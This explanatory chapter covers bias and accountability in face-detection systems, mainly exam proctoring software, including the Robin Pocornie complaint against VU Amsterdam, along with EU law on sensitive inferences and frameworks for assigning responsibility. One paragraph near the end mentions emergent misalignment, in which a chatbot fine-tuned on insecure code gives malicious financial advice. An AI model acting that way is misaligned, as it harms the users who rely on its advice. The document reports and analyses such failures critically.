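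A flag is also weak evidence of cheating. Suppose two students in a class of 100 cheat and the software flags both. At a 1% miss rate, it also flags about 18 of the 98 honest students, so about one in ten flagged students cheated. At a 10% miss rate, it flags about 86 honest students, and only about one in 44 flagged students cheated.

Real checks are not independent, since a student in a dim room usually stays there for the whole exam. Suppose the 10% rate comes entirely from one-fifth of the students, whose faces the software misses half the time. Then only about 20% of students get at least one false flag, compared with 88% if the checks were independent, but those students average ten false flags each over 20 checks.

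The Louisville researchers looked at one exam for each of about 357 students in four courses. The software flagged students with darker skin an average of 6.07 times, compared with 1.91 for medium skin and 1.19 for lighter skin. Darker-skinned students made up 11% of the sample and received about a third of the flags. They were flagged for 7.64% of their exam time, compared with 1.56% for the lightest group. Women with the darkest skin were the most likely to need review.

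These figures include flags for lost connections and other events, so they don't measure missed faces alone. The skin tone groups are also rough, because two researchers who sorted the same 40 photographs into six categories agreed only 47% of the time, so the study merged the six into three. Still, the gap is much larger than the gaps by skin type in the detector audits, perhaps because errors accumulate over repeated checks on the same person.

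An instructor who watches the video can dismiss a false flag, but a failed check at login is harder to correct because it can stop the exam from starting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, who tried to take a practice bar exam. He got a message that the software couldn't identify his face in poor lighting. He added lights and moved to the bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment. He came to suspect that the problem was his dark skin.

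### The complaint against VU Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, had similar trouble with online exams at VU Amsterdam in 2020–21. The university's monitoring software, made by Proctorio, displayed "room too dark" or "face not found", but worked when she shone a lamp directly on her face, according to Dutch News' *Software algorithm may have discriminated student* (2022). She complained to the university and then to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

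In December 2022 the institute issued an interim ruling that she had presented enough facts to support a suspicion of discrimination. It pointed to research showing that face recognition generally works worse on darker skin. The university then had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated. Erasmus Magazine's *anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the university had not disclosed other students' average login times, and that an outside investigation for Proctorio wasn't public. The institute's decisions are not binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages.

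In its final ruling, in October 2023, the institute mostly sided with the university. It accepted that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, and that hers came from causes such as a poor internet connection and her glasses. Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* adds that the institute did not fault the university for failing to test the software for discrimination beforehand. The university had relied on Proctorio's own information while under pressure from the pandemic. But the institute found that the university had discriminated by waiting seven months to deal with her complaint.

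The ruling is evidence about only one student. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) reports that the institute said such software might still discriminate in other situations. The comparison of logins is also limited, because Pocornie took exams with a lamp in her face and her login record may partly reflect how well the lamp worked. Testing the same student with and without the lamp and glasses would have separated their effects.

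Even good evidence about groups may not settle an individual case. If the software fails at rate $r_1$ for one group and $r_0$ for another, and the groups are otherwise alike, the share of the first group's failures that comes from the gap is

$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}$$

If the rates are 10% and 1%, the share is 90%. It is about 12% for the rates that Dooley and colleagues measured on damaged photographs, which were 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for people with lighter skin. If a court required a cause to be more likely than not, a 90% share would be enough, but a 12% share would fall far short unless the student had other evidence. Neither pair of rates comes from Proctorio, which denies that its software works less well on darker skin.

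In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised to the student, promised to review how it handles complaints, and said it would reconsider whether and how to hold exams remotely. The apology came after her exams, too late to restore the time she had lost in them.

### Inferring sexual orientation from photographs

The detectors that encoded race or gender were not designed to do so, but a person still has to extract that information and use it to harm somebody. Researchers have already tried to extract sexual orientation. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) reviews a study in which Wang and Kosinski used neural networks to extract features from social media photographs. Wang and Kosinski then trained a simple statistical model, much like a probe, to predict each person's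 self-reported orientation from those features. They reported 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 men are gay and the classifier correctly labels 81% of the gay men and 81% of the others. It would label about 40 gay men and 180 other men as gay, so fewer than one in five of the men it calls gay would be gay. Where people face violence or dismissal for being gay, everyone given that label is in danger. The gay men it identifies also lose control over who knows they are gay. People can't contest an inference they never learn about, and those who do learn of it can't make others forget it if it is true.

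Wang and Kosinski concluded that fixed facial features hold much of the information their classifier used to predict sexual orientation. The classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show this, because people choose their profile photographs, and pose, grooming and glasses might also predict orientation. If so, the classifier has learned a shortcut, but it could still expose people whose photographs fit the pattern.

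This example is a published experiment, so it shows what someone could do with a collection of photographs but doesn't document harm to a particular person. Andrews and colleagues also describe commercial products that claim to judge people from their appearance, including one marketed to defence contractors that supposedly predicts "pedophilia", "terrorism" and "bingo playing".

### What EU law says about sensitive inferences

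The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts this kind of inference. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a particular person. Exceptions include explicit consent.

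The EU's Court of Justice reads Article 9 broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20), it held that the prohibition covers data that reveal sexual orientation only indirectly, such as the name of a spouse or partner. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A company that infers ethnicity from faces therefore can't escape Article 9 by arguing that its guesses are often wrong. It is less clear whether a representation falls under the article before anyone has extracted an attribute from it.

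The AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover certain categorisation by law enforcement. It also doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which matters to auditors who need to compare results by group.

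Gender, age and health are not on that list. The Act classes biometric categorisation by other sensitive or protected attributes as high-risk, along with software that monitors students for cheating. High-risk systems will have to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A face detector whose representation happens to encode race doesn't categorise anyone by race, so the ban probably wouldn't apply until somebody built a race classifier from that representation.

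### Whether an error is anybody's fault

In the Dutch case, the university relied on the supplier's assurances, and the institute excused it. The complaint was not against the supplier, so nobody had to answer for the lack of an independent test. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, call this problem "many hands", one of four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum, a co-author, first described in 1996. In machine learning, one group may collect the data, another train a general model, a third fine-tune it and a fourth put it to use. The more people contribute, the harder it is for an injured person to find out whose choice caused the injury.

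Another barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs". In Nissenbaum's account, programmers treated bugs as natural hazards that nobody could prevent. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because any statistical method will make some errors. Their example is a skin cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. As long as it reaches 94%, its developers can say they expected every misdiagnosis.

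The invented face detector shows the flaw in that defence. If its makers had promised 94% accuracy, they could have called all its errors expected, although most of them were on dim faces and animals. Designers may be able to keep errors from falling mostly on certain people even when they can't lower the overall error rate. Cooper and colleagues also observe that once tools exist to find a kind of error, people start to regard it as negligence rather than an expected error.

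They also object to blaming the software itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helps cause the death but has no intentions.

Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that responsibility is easier to trace than this suggests, because people make deliberate choices at every stage of a system's life. He divides these choices into five layers. The right-hand column applies them to exam monitoring.

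| Layer | What people decide | Example in exam monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system optimises | Minimising average error across all faces |
| 1. Training | Which data and methods shape it | Which faces to collect, and in what light |
| 2. Deployment | Where it runs and with what safeguards | Making the exam depend on face detection, with or without another way in |
| 3. Use | What instructions to give it | Which events the instructor tells it to flag |
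| 4. Duty of care | How to respond when it causes harm | How quickly to deal with a complaint |

For each layer, Hilbert would ask whether the party made the choice itself, whether that choice caused a foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility the party bears. He compares a model to a die. The manufacturer of a fair die chooses the number of sides, so it answers for the range of outcomes, even though it doesn't choose which number comes up. Similarly, a developer can answer for how often the detector misses faces in dim light, even if the developer can't predict a particular miss.

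The scheme fits the Dutch case quite well. The only discrimination the institute found, the seven-month delay, belongs to layer 4, and its judgment about the lack of testing concerns layer 2. But everyone in the chain made deliberate choices, so intention doesn't separate those who should pay from those who shouldn't. That depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Hilbert also writes mainly about American law, and he accepts that proving fault inside an opaque model is hard. He proposes presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and letting the company try to prove otherwise. The Dutch interim ruling shifted the burden of proof in much the same way, and the university then met it.

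van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the remaining errors. They argue that nobody can fully align autonomous robots with human values. People disagree about which values to choose and who may choose them, values change over time, and designers may be unable to convey them in all their complexity. Some incidents will therefore always occur, and society has to decide which ones it can accept. They compare this to building a playground. The builders can't stop every fall, but they can limit the height and put soft ground underneath.

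By their standard, misalignment is acceptable only if the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified, and people can revise their assessment of it. An exam program could limit the risk by having a person check a student's identity when the software fails to detect a face, so that the failure never ends the exam. Revising the assessment would mean treating complaints as evidence, which is hard if nobody looks at them for seven months.

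The argument that some misalignment is unavoidable is weaker for a face detector than for a robot that keeps learning. People may disagree about how a household robot should behave, but few dispute that an exam program should detect students of every skin colour. Some missed faces are still unavoidable, such as when the camera records too little light. A developer could use "some misalignment will always remain" as the same excuse that Cooper and colleagues criticise, but van Lier and colleagues require someone to justify the risk that remains. That still leaves open who decides whether the risk is acceptable. A university may accept a 1% average miss rate that is intolerable to the few students who account for most of the misses.

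### What foreseeability requires

Hilbert's test is whether a *category* of harm was a foreseeable risk of the choices people made. For exam software, a reasonable category might be "fails to detect students with dark skin in ordinary rooms". Almost any developer can foresee that a model will make some errors, so if that were enough for liability, developers would answer for everything. They would answer for nothing if the law required them to foresee that the model would miss Robin Pocornie on a particular morning, which nobody can do.

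Universities had grounds to suspect this before the pandemic. The Louisville study cites a 2018 comparison in which software that classified gender did worst on Black women, and a 2019 test of 189 face recognition systems, most of which had different error rates for different demographic groups. But it notes that most earlier research concerned recognition or classification, while exam software has to detect whether a face is there. The earlier results therefore suggested that exam software might have similar problems, but not how large they would be.

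When a risk is foreseeable but its size is not, the obvious duty is to test, and the amount of testing needed depends on how common the failure is. If the software misses 10% of darker-skinned students at login, a trial with 30 of them has a 96% chance of producing at least one miss. A university could run that trial in an afternoon. If a photo app applies a racist label to one photograph in 10,000, a test needs about 30,000 suitable photographs for a similar chance of finding the error. The company would do better to search for that particular mistake, but someone has to anticipate it first.

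After 2015, Google had little excuse for not anticipating that its systems might mistake Black people for animals. Years later, its Nest home-security camera made this error with some Black people during internal testing, a person familiar with the incident told The New York Times. Google fixed the problem before customers had access to the product. Because people found the error before release, it didn't cause the public humiliation that the earlier one had.

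Published research also changes what people can foresee. Before anyone reported emergent misalignment, a company that fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code had little reason to expect it to give malicious advice about money. A company that does so now has much less excuse. The supplier will usually learn of such findings sooner than its customers, so it makes sense to expect more from the supplier. The Dutch ruling made allowance for the university's position in 2020, but a university that bought the same software today would have the case as a warning.

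### Harm without a learning failure

A system can also harm people by learning exactly what its designers intended. Suppose a government uses face recognition to identify everyone who attends a lawful protest, and the system makes no mistakes in any light or for any group. The protesters lose their privacy because the system identifies them correctly.

In that setting, fixing incomplete learning can increase the harm. Detecting dark-skinned faces as reliably as light-skinned ones helps a dark-skinned student log in to an exam, but it also helps a government follow dark-skinned protesters whom an older camera would have missed.

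This objection is correct, and it limits the usefulness of the three-way division. Designers can compare the intended and learned categories to find out whether a model does what they wanted, but they also need to ask whether anyone should want it. A model can do great harm without failing in any of the three ways, and a failure may harm nobody.

Some systems are trained to judge character from faces, though a person's face may have no sound connection to their character. Andrews and colleagues describe a study by Wu and Zhang, who trained networks on identity photographs of Chinese citizens and reported 89.51% accuracy at detecting "criminality". The photographs labelled criminal showed people the police had arrested. Arrest depends on whom the police stop and suspect as well as on who commits crimes. Even a perfect score would therefore have shown only that the network could recognise arrested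 people in that collection, not that it could recognise criminals.

Wu and Zhang's method depended on people's decisions about whom to arrest and which photographs to use, but they described it as free of human bias because it used only still images of faces. Andrews and colleagues find a similar problem in the personality studies they review, which treated a model's accuracy as evidence that character shows in the face. An accurate model makes this reasoning look more convincing, and someone who accepts it may refuse a person a job or search them on the street because of their face.

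Hilbert cites a less clear-cut example from healthcare. Hospitals in the United States used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers wanted to identify patients' health needs, but they chose past healthcare costs as the target to predict. This choice restricted Black patients' access to care and left them sicker than white patients. The model may have predicted costs very well, so its learning may not have failed in the narrow sense, but the designers had specified the wrong target, as with a badly chosen reward.

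Hospitals can fix that fault by measuring health more directly and training a new model. A network meant to detect criminality from faces has no similar fix, because more photographs of arrested people, even in better light and from every group, would only teach it to predict arrests more accurately.
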